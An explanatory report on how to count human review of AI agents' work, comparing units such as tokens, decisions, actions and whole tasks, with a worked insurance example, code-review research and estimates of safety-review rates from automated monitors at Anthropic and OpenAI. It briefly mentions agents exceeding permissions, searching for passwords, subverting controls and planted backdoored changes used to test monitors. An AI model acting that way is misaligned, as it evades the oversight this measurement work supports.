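# Counting human review of AI work: units, denominators and what counts as inspected

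## What review coverage measures

Review coverage, one of the simplest measures of human oversight, is the share of AI-produced work that people have inspected, usually given as a percentage. The result depends on how the counting is done, so two people can calculate coverage for the same week of work without making a mistake and report very different percentages.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a file system, a browser or a payment system. In one week, this agent settles 200 claims, each of which is one task. For each claim, it takes 25 logged actions and makes 4 decisions. The work on each claim totals 20,000 tokens of text, including a 400-token letter to the customer that contains only the final decision. An employee reads 100 of the letters and, for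 4 of those 100 claims, also reads the complete log.

Review coverage is the share of an agent's work that a person reviewed. A truthful figure can be as low as 2% or as high as 50%, depending on what counts as one piece of work, which work goes into the total, and what a person must do before a piece counts as inspected.

### The terms and the fraction

A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or writes, either a short word or a piece of a longer one. In English, 400 tokens are about 300 words, and 20,000 tokens are about 15,000. An action is one step by which an agent affects or queries something outside itself, usually a single tool call, such as looking up a policy or releasing a payment. A trajectory, or transcript, is the full record of one run of an agent, such as the complete log of an insurance claim. It contains the instructions, the recorded reasoning, the actions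 with their results, and the final report. Much of the evidence on review comes from software, where the usual unit of work is the pull request, a set of changes to a code base that a developer or an agent submits for review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

Any of these can serve as the unit, the thing one counts. Once the unit is fixed, coverage is a simple fraction:

Review coverage = inspected units of AI work ÷ all units of AI work in the stated population

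The numerator is the number of units that received the kind of human attention the metric's definition requires. The denominator is the size of the population, meaning all the units the reported figure is meant to describe. Both must use the same unit, and everything in the numerator must also be in the denominator. The quickest answer to the insurer's question breaks this rule by dividing the 100 letters the employee read by the 200 claims the agent settled. Dividing 100 letters by 200 letters gives the coverage of letters. To report the same number as coverage of claims, the insurer needs a further rule that reading the letter is enough to inspect the claim, and whoever receives the figure should know about that rule.

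If the agent also drafted settlements that the insurer never sent, somebody has to decide whether to count those drafts in the denominator. "Inspected" also needs a definition, since it could mean anything from glancing at a letter to retracing all 25 actions behind it.

Correct coverage figures for real data vary just as much, depending on which reviews and pull requests are counted. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub and found some recorded review for 12,975 of them (38.6%). In 7,625 of those cases, all the reviewers were AI systems, so counting only pull requests with a human reviewer leaves 5,350 and lowers coverage to 15.9%. Coverage was higher among the 9,616 agent-written pull requests in repositories where the dataset also had human-written ones.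 Of these, 71.1% had some review and 30.1% had a human reviewer.

### Origins in software research

Review coverage is older than AI agents, because programmers have long read each other's changes before accepting them. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied whether software is better when more of it is reviewed. They defined coverage in two ways. The proportion of reviewed changes counts each change once, regardless of size. The proportion of reviewed churn counts the lines added plus the lines removed. The two can differ widely. If a colleague reviews nine one-line fixes to part of a program but nobody reviews a 991-line addition, coverage is 90% by changes and 0.9% by churn.

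The team studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one release each of VTK and ITK, toolkits for 3D graphics and image analysis. All three open-source projects used Gerrit, a review tool that leaves an identifier in each change it lets through, so the team could match code changes with their review records. For each component (a directory of code), they compared review coverage with the number of defects that developers fixed in the six months after release. They used a regression to control for other factors associated with defects, such as the component's size, earlier defects and number of occasional contributors.

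The original sample also included Android and LibreOffice, but the team dropped both because it could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of LibreOffice's to a review. It would be risky to read those percentages as coverage, because a change with no linked review may have gone unreviewed or may have been reviewed somewhere that Gerrit did not record.

Higher coverage was associated with fewer defects in all four releases, though it added significant explanatory power in only two, Qt 5.0.0 and VTK. The models predict at least one defect after release in a typical component when coverage falls below 60% for Qt 5.0.0 and below 29% for VTK.

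In Qt 5.0.0, 90% of all components had 100% review coverage, so the fact that 222 of the 254 components with defects after release (87%) also had full coverage is not strong evidence that review does nothing. Calculated from the study's counts, 18% of the fully covered components had defects, against 23% of the rest, and the team found no significant difference between the groups. In Qt 5.1.0 the gap was much wider, 11% against 35%, and the difference was significant. Where people review nearly everything, as they did in Qt, coverage varies too little between components to explain much about which ones have defects.

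The two definitions of coverage, one based on the count of changes and the other on churn, were so closely correlated across components that McIntosh and colleagues could not use both in one model. They kept the count of changes because it was simpler, and substituting churn made no discernible difference. That result from their projects does not show that the two measures would agree for the insurer, whose employee read 400 of 20,000 tokens for 96 of the 100 claims she looked at.

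### Why people want the figure now

The typical engineer at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. But a reviewer who means to read every line still has eight times as many to read, whether they are good or not. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude writes it.

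Other companies seem to be in a similar position. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In addition, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code the same agents wrote, which bears directly on what coverage should count. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some caution. However, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reach a compatible result using a different method. They find that large gains in writing code shrink on the way to released software, which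 they attribute to human bottlenecks in the production chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, roughly meaning that more AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort.

Some AI work is too large for people to read in full. When OpenAI used about 10,000 coordinated agents to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the agents generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them. Low coverage was not a major concern in that case because a computer could verify the resulting proof. Computers cannot verify most insurance settlements or most decisions about how to train the next AI model in this way.

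Companies, outside auditors and governments want some sign of whether human evaluation is keeping pace with AI work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Companies could use measures of this gap to decide whether to invest more in oversight, and policymakers could use them to decide what to make companies report or whether to require a minimum of human involvement. Review coverage is a measure of the oversight a process gets. It is distinct from capacity, since a company may have enough reviewers but not use them, to save money or time. It also doesn't measure how much oversight a process needs, since 2% coverage could be ample for routine windscreen claims but far too low for disputed injury claims.

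Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimate that humans review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies that the agents produce some 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People review about 50 of these, so coverage is 0.0001% or less. The unit here is the transcript, and the population is the activity on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A transcript counts as inspected only if a person examined it as part of dedicated safety review. An engineer's reading of an agent's pull request before merging it is not counted, so the figure is compatible with a good deal of ordinary code review.

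Review coverage has also risen in some settings. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked agent-written pull requests on GitHub, counting only those that developers had merged. More than half had received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had dropped towards 14%, about the same as for human-written code. The drop may be good news, but Agarwal and colleagues also found that whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code can depend on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

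Companies publish review coverage figures voluntarily and use their own definitions. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to write a common standard. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended mandatory reporting of a related measure, the degree to which AI systems carry out AI research on their own. That measure shows how much work people have handed over but doesn't show how much of it they check.

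### Coverage and what the reviewer catches

Coverage does not measure whether the reviewer caught anything. If the insurer's employee reads 100 letters and spots six wrong settlements, and a colleague reads the same 100 and spots none, their coverage is the same. If the errors are in the log, even a perfect reader could not do much better than the colleague, because the letters contain only the outcome.

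McIntosh and colleagues found many defects in software components with full review coverage, so they examined how those components had been reviewed. They recorded whether only the author had approved a change, whether approval came faster than a reading speed of 200 lines an hour would allow, and whether anyone else on the team had commented. Components with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases they could test (VTK had too few fully covered components). The largest estimated effect was in Qt 5.0.0, where components in which only the author had approved at least 84% of changes had an estimated five additional defects. These are correlations, and developers may simply discuss neglected code less. But the coverage figure didn't reflect these differences in review, because it was 100% for every component. In a longer version of the work, *An Empirical Study of the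 Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) added the reviewers' expertise in the subject and found that it was also significantly linked to quality.

One remedy is to record results alongside coverage. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies record, for each sampled piece of AI-generated research work, whether and how a person reviewed it, which defects were found, how severe they were, and whether they were found before or after the work went into use. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these records would not distinguish work whose defects are never found from work that has none.

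Planting known errors makes it possible to measure what share of them reviewers catch. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays and measures how many the screeners spot. Pistillo and colleagues propose seeding AI agents' activity with flaws, such as a backdoored code change, and measuring the share that gets past both automated monitors and human reviewers. Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

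## The candidate units, from token to whole task

In one week, the insurer's agent processes 4 million tokens, takes 5,000 actions, makes 800 decisions, writes 200 letters and completes 200 tasks. It also makes a payment on each claim it accepts. A count in any one of these units leaves something out.

Four tests help in choosing a unit. People should be able to count it from existing records, or nobody can check the denominator. It should be stable, so that the count changes when the amount of work changes and not when someone updates the logging software or merges two files. A reviewer should be able to look at one unit and judge whether the agent got it right. And the unit should be tied to possible harm, so that a high review rate means people have looked at most of what could go wrong.

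### Tokens

Tokens are easy to count because AI companies usually charge by the token and so meter them. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends logging how many tokens go into a model and how many come out. Token counts capture the amount of reading better than any other unit does. For example, the full log of an insurance claim takes about fifty times as long to read as the letter.

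A reviewer cannot judge a single token on its own. In "we will not pay for the roof", "not" reverses the meaning of the letter, but a reviewer who saw only that word could not tell whether it belonged there. Token counts also give every token the same weight, so a settlement amount that takes up three tokens would count for far less than three hundred tokens of the agent's notes on the weather that day.

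Token counts can overstate how much text there is to review, because an agent's model typically receives the whole history of the task again each time it chooses the next step, and OpenTelemetry's count of input tokens includes text reused from a cache. If each of the 25 steps in a claim adds 800 tokens, the input counts add up to 240,000, although the claim contains only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. Someone who read every word once would appear to have read about 8% of the input tokens. Models also split text differently, so the insurer could get a different count for the same letters after switching models.

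Logging software that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out the instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive. A company that keeps this default and doesn't store the text elsewhere has an exact denominator but no text for a reviewer to read.

### Documents

A document is a piece of content that someone saves, sends or submits as one item, such as a letter, a report or a pull request. The "contribution" that some software projects ask people to review is usually a document. Documents are easy to count because file systems, mail servers and code-hosting sites give each one an identifier and a date. Other people receive and rely on documents, and reviewers are used to reading them. But a document omits whatever the agent did without writing it down there, which in the insurer's case is nearly everything.

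The main difficulty is that a document can be any size. If the agent put all 200 settlements into one weekly spreadsheet, the insurer would have one document instead of 200, with just as many settlements to check. Even a short letter can contain several assertions, for example that the policy excludes flood damage, that the customer reported the loss late and that she has 30 days to appeal. A reviewer might check the deadline and accept the other two without checking them. The insurer could count assertions instead, but somebody would have to decide where each one begins and ends, because file systems don't record that.

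### Decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

A decision is a choice between possible outcomes that affects a person, a thing or the agent's next step. The 4 decisions in each insurance claim might be whether the policy was in force, whether it covers the damage, whether the claim looks fraudulent and how much to pay. Reviewers most want to judge these decisions, and a wrong one can do direct harm.

Decisions are hard to find in the records. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A payment receives a risk score of 0.72 and goes through because the threshold for human review is 0.75. If the payment later turns out to be fraud, an investigator needs the score, the threshold, the rules the system applied and the reasons for choosing that threshold. Ordinary logs often show only that a decision took place and which system made it.

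With agents, there may be no single event to record. A lead agent may divide up a goal, delegate the parts to other agents, review their results and delegate again, so the final decision is a network of smaller ones. Solozobov rates four kinds of system on whether they automatically produce six types of evidence about their decisions. Systems with fixed rules fully supply five of the six, and agents fully supply none. He based these ratings on how such systems are built and did not measure running systems. Developers who log more could presumably supply more of the evidence.

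The SCHUFA ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (*OQ v Land Hessen*, C-634/21, 2023) shows why it matters which step counts as the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and supplies them to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

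Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation does not define "decision", but the EU's Court of Justice held that the concept is broad enough to include a credit score. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that receives too low a score refuses the loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself the automated decision.

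The Court's main practical reason was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally lacks the information to do so. Under the Court's reading, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

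The ruling changes where review must happen. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants with low scores, and an employee signs every refusal without being able to see how SCHUFA arrived at the score. People have reviewed all 1,000 decisions if the refusal counts as the decision, but none if the score does, because nobody examined the score before it settled the outcome. More employees would not help unless they could question the score, and if they regularly overruled it, the bank would no longer be drawing strongly on it. The insurer could have the same problem. If its agent's finding of fraud nearly always leads to a refusal, a person needs to review that finding rather than just read the refusal letter afterwards.

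The Court was interpreting a right under data protection law, and it did not require a person to check every score. Its test also depends on what the lender does. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, noted that it was less clear that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's account of how lenders use scores. It seems, then, that the same score could be a decision at a bank that nearly always follows it and only an input at a bank that gives it little weight. The number of decisions would then change even though the scoring system did the same work.

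Decisions also differ greatly in size. After a storm, an agent might decide that every claim under €500 from a certain town qualifies for immediate payment, and that one decision could trigger a thousand payments.

### Transactions

A transaction is a transfer of money, goods or rights, such as a payment, refund or share trade, that a system of record completes either in full or not at all. Transactions are countable and stable because a ledger records the amount, time and parties, and an accountant can compare it with bank statements. Each transaction also has a value in money, so a reviewer can start with the largest. Auditors often work from such ledgers, and their standards have their own rules for choosing sampling units.

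The ledger has no record of payments that should have been made but weren't. If the agent wrongly rejects 60 claims, those customers may suffer the most serious harm of the week, but a reviewer has no payments to examine. Some of the customers may appeal, which creates a case file. But Solozobov points out that in many settings people who are wrongly refused have no accessible way to appeal, as when an automated system suspends their welfare payments. These errors can therefore leave as little trace as an unnoticed fraud.

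In the storm payments case, an employee who examined the €500 rule closely would have reviewed the only choice the agent made but none of the thousand transactions. A colleague who checked that ten payments had gone to the right accounts would have covered 1% of the transactions, and could easily miss that the rule should never have applied to that town.

### Agent actions and recordable events

The action, usually a single tool call, is the natural unit for checking what an agent does on the way to its result, such as opening a file it had no reason to open. Logging software can record actions automatically, but the count depends on what the software is set to treat as an event.

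OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines a trace as the path of a request through an application, and a span as one unit of work within that path. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time and the identifier of any larger span it belongs to. It can also contain events, which each mark a single moment. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents provide separate types of span for running the agent, calling the model and using a tool. If the insurer's agent calls its model once before each action, a claim produces 51 spans: 1 for the agent, 25 for the model calls and 25 for the tool uses, which are the only spans that are actions.

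Other formats would give different totals. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that records a tool call and the tool's response as separate events, so the same 25 actions would produce 50 events. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a broader activity log that records the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the code that interprets the model's answers. Each format is sensible for its purpose, but a reader who sees "events reviewed: 10%" needs to know which one the company used.

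The formats also change. The OpenTelemetry project dropped separate events for each message because they filled long conversations with detail that was hard to search, according to a history of its conventions by the database company Greptime (2026). A later version split the span for running an agent into two types. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and by 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release. Existing logging software is supposed to keep producing the older format unless someone opts in to the new one, so two teams in one company could record identical work differently.

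The action doesn't work as a unit when a command runs a script. An agent can write a program that changes a thousand customer records and then start it with one tool call. The log shows one action, just as it would for looking up a postcode. OpenTelemetry also makes the arguments and results of a tool call optional, so the entry might contain little more than the tool's name.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents and had Claude classify them. It used the tool call as its unit because it could not reliably tell which of a customer's requests belonged to the same session. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so most actions in a random sample would probably have done little lasting damage.

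Anthropic also found that 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. It treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Agents that take many steps also count for more in a sample of tool calls. If one agent takes 1,000 actions under supervision and nine agents take 10 each with nobody watching, a human is involved in 92% of the actions but with only 10% of the agents.

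The EU's AI Act requires event logging but doesn't specify what unit counts as an event. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for screening job applicants, must allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The Act defines these events by purpose, as those relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it. Either a tool call or a whole session could qualify.

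Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. This is close to a ready-made coverage record because it includes both the uses and the human checkers. For other high-risk systems, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the company providing the system largely decides how much detail to log. The Act's stated aim is traceability, but it doesn't define the term. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) therefore includes questions about which events companies capture and whether they keep the full content or only metadata.

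Technical standards may narrow the choice before the duty takes effect. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the effective date as 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that two standards were still being prepared in June 2026. According to the German technology association VDE, the European draft has companies identify the appropriate events through risk management. Two companies that assess the risks differently could therefore still log different events.

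A complete list of actions would supply the denominator but not the number reviewed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls omit where a person exercised oversight and who owned the final decision, and it proposes a format that would record both. Without such a record, the insurer can count 5,000 actions in a week but cannot tell from the log which ones its employee looked at.

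### Whole tasks

A whole task is all the work that agents do towards one assigned goal, from the assignment to the outcome, such as handling an insurance claim. A count of tasks includes refusals, which a count of transactions leaves out. Reviewing a whole task also shows each action in context, so a reviewer can check whether the customer got what she was owed, which is usually what matters. However, a count of tasks doesn't reflect their size, since claims for a cracked windscreen and a disputed injury are one task each.

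Logs do not always show where a task begins and ends. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, distinguish a session, which is one run of an agent or one conversation, from a process, which may take several sessions but has one outcome. They would identify a support case by its ticket number and a piece of software development by the resulting commit (the saved code change). The commit doesn't exist when the first session starts, so somebody has to link the earlier logs to it afterwards. Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a signed record that makes this link, but they have not reported on its use.

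Anthropic can link the sessions of its own coding product, and it counted about 400,000 whole sessions instead of tool calls in a later study of how people use the product. A session still doesn't correspond exactly to a task, because a programmer may work on one fault across several sessions or fix several faults in one.

Some tasks never end. In its tool-call study, Anthropic found agents that repeatedly check whether a computer system is healthy. Such an agent may have had one task since someone switched it on, and if a task counts as inspected only once it is complete, that task can never count as inspected. The insurer could count each day's checks as a task, but it would be inventing that boundary. Insurance claims have a milder form of the problem, because a customer can appeal months after the agent has closed the file.

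Agents can also create tasks for other agents. If the insurer's agent asks a second agent to value a damaged car and a third to look for signs of fraud, the week could contain 200 tasks or 600, depending on whether delegated work is counted separately. Likewise, the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem could be counted as doing one task or 10,000. Kainan and Hershman's format has an optional field for the session that started another session, which would let a reviewer reassemble the whole task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such reassembly as essential, because an agent's audit trail has to reconstruct an extended chain of decisions and actions. Reassembling the chain does not settle how much of it a person must see before the whole task counts as reviewed.

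### How the six units score

The ratings below are judgements about an agent like the insurer's, and another kind of agent could earn different ones.

| Unit | Countable from records | Stable over time | Meaningful to a reviewer | Tied to possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Good | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Document | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Decision | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |
| Transaction | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
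| Agent action | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Whole task | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |

The whole task does well here largely because insurers assigned file numbers to claims long before they had AI agents. For an agent that monitors a computer network all year, the task would rate poorly on the first two tests, and the action might be the better choice despite its faults. The units that are easiest to count also tend to be less informative. Existing systems can supply counts of tokens and transactions with almost no extra work, but someone has to design a record of decisions and persuade developers to fill it in.

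### Whether one unit could serve every purpose

The main argument for a single unit is that it allows comparison. A regulator cannot rank two insurers if one reports the share of letters that people read and the other reports the share of actions. A fixed unit would also stop companies from choosing the one that gives them the highest figure. The choice of unit may sometimes matter less than it seems, since McIntosh and colleagues got much the same results when they replaced the number of changes with the number of changed lines.

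Companies could go further and use the action as a base unit for building all the others. Actions are small and software can log them, so a task would be a group of actions with the same claim number. This works for some purposes, but it can miss decisions. For example, an agent's most important decision may be not to refer a suspicious claim to an investigator, which involves no tool call.

The stronger argument against a single unit is that people want coverage figures for different reasons. A manager planning reviewers' hours needs to know how much text there is. A regulator concerned about unfair refusals needs a count of decisions or claims, and a security team looking for an agent that exceeded its permissions needs a count of actions. Chan and colleagues take a similar view of measuring automation in AI research, proposing separate metrics for areas including AI use in high-stakes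 decisions, the permissions AI systems have and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls. They think the metrics are most useful in combination because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

The unit that people review can also change as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Oversight would therefore appear to fall if measured by approved actions and to rise if measured by interrupted turns. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, a conclusion in which it has a commercial interest.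 An interruption doesn't prove that the user had been following the work closely, but a regulator that counted only actions would probably misread what experienced users do.

So each purpose can have a single unit, but using the same unit for all of them looks like a mistake. The insurer could attach the claim number to every tool call, decision record, payment and letter, and note which of them a person had looked at. It could then report review coverage to its regulator in claims and plan its staffing in tokens. Anyone who doubted one figure could calculate another from the same records.

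## How the choice of unit changes the percentage

In one week, an employee at the insurer read 50%, 14%, 3% or 2% of the agent's work, depending on the unit. The 50% figure counts letters, since she read 100 of the 200 that the agent wrote.

In a count of decisions, each letter counts as one because it states only the final decision on the claim. The reviewer read only the letter for 96 claims, which gives 96 decisions. For the other 4 claims, she read the complete logs, which show all four decisions on each claim. These add 16 decisions, for a total of 112 out of 800.

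The 20,000 tokens for each claim include the letter, so the 4 claims whose complete logs she read total 80,000 tokens. The other 96 letters add 38,400, so she read 118,400 of the 4 million tokens. Actions appear only in the logs, and the 4 logs contain 25 each, so she read 100 of the 5,000 actions.

| Unit | Inspected | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Decision | (96 × 1) + (4 × 4) = 112 | 200 × 4 = 800 | 14% |
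| Token | (96 × 400) + (4 × 20,000) = 118,400 | 200 × 20,000 = 4,000,000 | 2.96% |
| Action | 4 × 25 = 100 | 200 × 25 = 5,000 | 2% |

These figures also depend on what counts as inspection. Sending the letter is presumably one of the 25 actions, so if reading a letter counts as inspecting that action, coverage of actions nearly doubles, to 3.9% (196 of 5,000). Coverage of whole claims is 2% if the employee has to read the complete log and 50% if reading the letter is enough.

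### Coverage by count and coverage by size

A simple identity shows how much coverage by count and coverage by size differ. It holds for any measure of size, such as tokens, lines of code or euros paid.

Call the size of each unit s. Let r be 1 for a unit that somebody reviewed and 0 for a unit that nobody reviewed, so that coverage by count is the mean of r. Coverage weighted by size is the total size of the reviewed units divided by the total size of all units. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the number of units gives

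Coverage weighted by size = mean of (r × s) ÷ mean of s

The covariance of r and s shows whether reviewed units tend to be larger or smaller than the rest. By definition,

Covariance of r and s = mean of (r × s) − (mean of r) × (mean of s)

Solving this for the mean of r × s and substituting it into the first equation gives

Coverage weighted by size = coverage by count + (covariance of r and s ÷ mean size)

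Suppose a software team merges 100 changes in a month. It reviews 90 changes of 10 lines each and skips 10 changes of 1,000 lines each. Coverage by change is 90%, but coverage by line is 8.3%, because the team reviewed 900 of 10,900 lines. The difference equals the covariance of r and s divided by the mean of s, where r is 1 for a reviewed change and 0 for a skipped one, and s is the change's size in lines. The mean of s is 10,900 ÷ 100 = 109, and the mean of r × s is 900 ÷ 100 = 9. The covariance is therefore 9 − (0.9 × 109) = −89.1. Dividing this by 109 gives −0.817, and 0.9 − 0.817 = 0.083, or 8.3%.

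A quicker way to do this by hand is to take coverage by count, multiply it by the average size of the reviewed units, and divide by the average size of all units. Here that is 90% × 10 ÷ 109, which is again 8.3%.

The two figures agree when the covariance is zero. This happens if all the units are the same size, if people review everything or nothing, or if the reviewed units are as large on average as the unreviewed ones. Choosing units at random makes the figures agree on average, but they can differ widely in a single draw. If the team picked 10 of its 100 changes at random, it would have about a one in three chance of missing all the large ones. Coverage would then be 10% by change and 0.9% by line.

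Reviewers who pick out the large units get the opposite result. Suppose the insurer pays €20,000 on each of 10 claims and €500 on each of the other 190. An employee who checks only the 10 large payments has covered 5% of the payments and 68% of the money.

The same effect appears in the employee's own reading if the insurer files each letter separately from the rest of the record on that claim. There are then 400 documents, and she read 104 of them, or 26%. The average document has 10,000 tokens, but the average document she read has about 1,140, because nearly all the documents she read were letters. Multiplying 26% by 1,140 ÷ 10,000 gives the 3% in the table.

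The insurer could report 50% of claims but only 3% of tokens because a claim counted as inspected even when the employee had read only 2% of its text. To correct for this, let r be the fraction of each claim that she read, which is 1 for 4 claims, 0.02 for 96 and 0 for the remaining 100. The mean of r is 2.96%. Every claim has 20,000 tokens, so if the claim is the unit, the covariance is zero and weighting by size does not change the percentage.

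### Safety review at Anthropic and OpenAI

Changing the population can affect the percentage even more than changing the unit. Pistillo and colleagues infer a safety review rate at Anthropic of 0.00005% to 0.0001% of all transcripts, or at most one in a million. The same 50 reviews amount to 0.05%, or one in 2,000, of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that the monitors flag each week.

The 0.05% figure is the better guide to what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Another automated stage filters the flags and summarises the transcripts before people see them. If that stage discards only false alarms, 50 transcripts a week might be all that need human review. But Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate the summarising or the human review. It is therefore hard to know how many real problems are flagged but never reach a reviewer.

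Measuring in tokens would probably give a higher percentage than measuring in transcripts. A long transcript gives a monitor more chances to find something suspicious, so the 50 that people review are likely to be longer than average. But they would have to be at least 100 times the average length for coverage by token to reach 0.01%, even if people read them in full rather than relying on the summaries.

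Pistillo and colleagues put the rate for OpenAI higher, at 0.001% to 0.01%. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts that the company escalated to its safety and security teams. The range is tenfold only because "tens of millions" could mean anything from 10 million, which gives a rate of 0.01%, to nearly 100 million, which gives just over 0.001%.

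The numerator is uncertain too. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from OpenAI staff who were deliberately testing the system, so the rate for ordinary work must be lower. OpenAI also counted alerts by conversation and monitored work by trajectory. If one conversation can contain several trajectories, the numerator and denominator are in different units.

OpenAI's 1,000 conversations in five months come to about 46 a week, almost the same as Anthropic's 50. On these estimates, OpenAI's rate is still between 10 and 200 times Anthropic's, because the denominators differ. OpenAI counted tens of millions of trajectories in five months, while Anthropic's agents seem to produce at least 50 million transcripts a week. Some of that difference is probably real growth, because OpenAI published its figures in March 2026 and Anthropic's are from the summer. Some could also come from what each company counts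 as one transcript.

The OpenAI estimate, like the one for Anthropic, leaves out engineers' everyday reading of agents' work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a separate heading for informal monitoring during ordinary internal use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also puts reviews of pull requests under a different heading from the offline monitoring that produces the 50 transcripts. There seems to be a lot of this everyday review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the constraint on development at the company, which suggests that people look at more than one piece of work in a million.

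If everyday reading counted, and engineers read just one transcript in every thousand while working with their agents, coverage would be 0.1%, at least a thousand times the figure for safety review. But an engineer who approves a pull request has usually read the code the agent produced and may never have opened the transcript. She might catch a bug in the code without knowing that the agent had searched for passwords while writing it. Adding her pull requests to the 50 transcripts would mix two units, code changes and transcripts.

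The objection is therefore correct about some of what Pistillo and colleagues write. In their summary, they write that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, which is almost certainly too low if "review" has its ordinary meaning. Later they write that less than 0.01% reaches dedicated human safety review, and the objection doesn't apply to that claim.

### Blocked actions and flagged transcripts

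Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents the company's oversight metrics, which include coverage (the share of agent activity that passes through an automated monitor), how long review takes and how often the system escalates something. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company described its methods so that other AI companies could take the same measurements. That would allow comparisons between companies if they all use the same units.

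Anthropic's figures use different units. A Korean summary, Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the results for August 2026 as 100% monitor coverage, 0.002% blocked and about 50 human reviews a week. The 0.002% is the share of actions that a monitor stopped before they took effect. Anthropic's offline monitors examine transcripts afterwards and flag one or two in every thousand.

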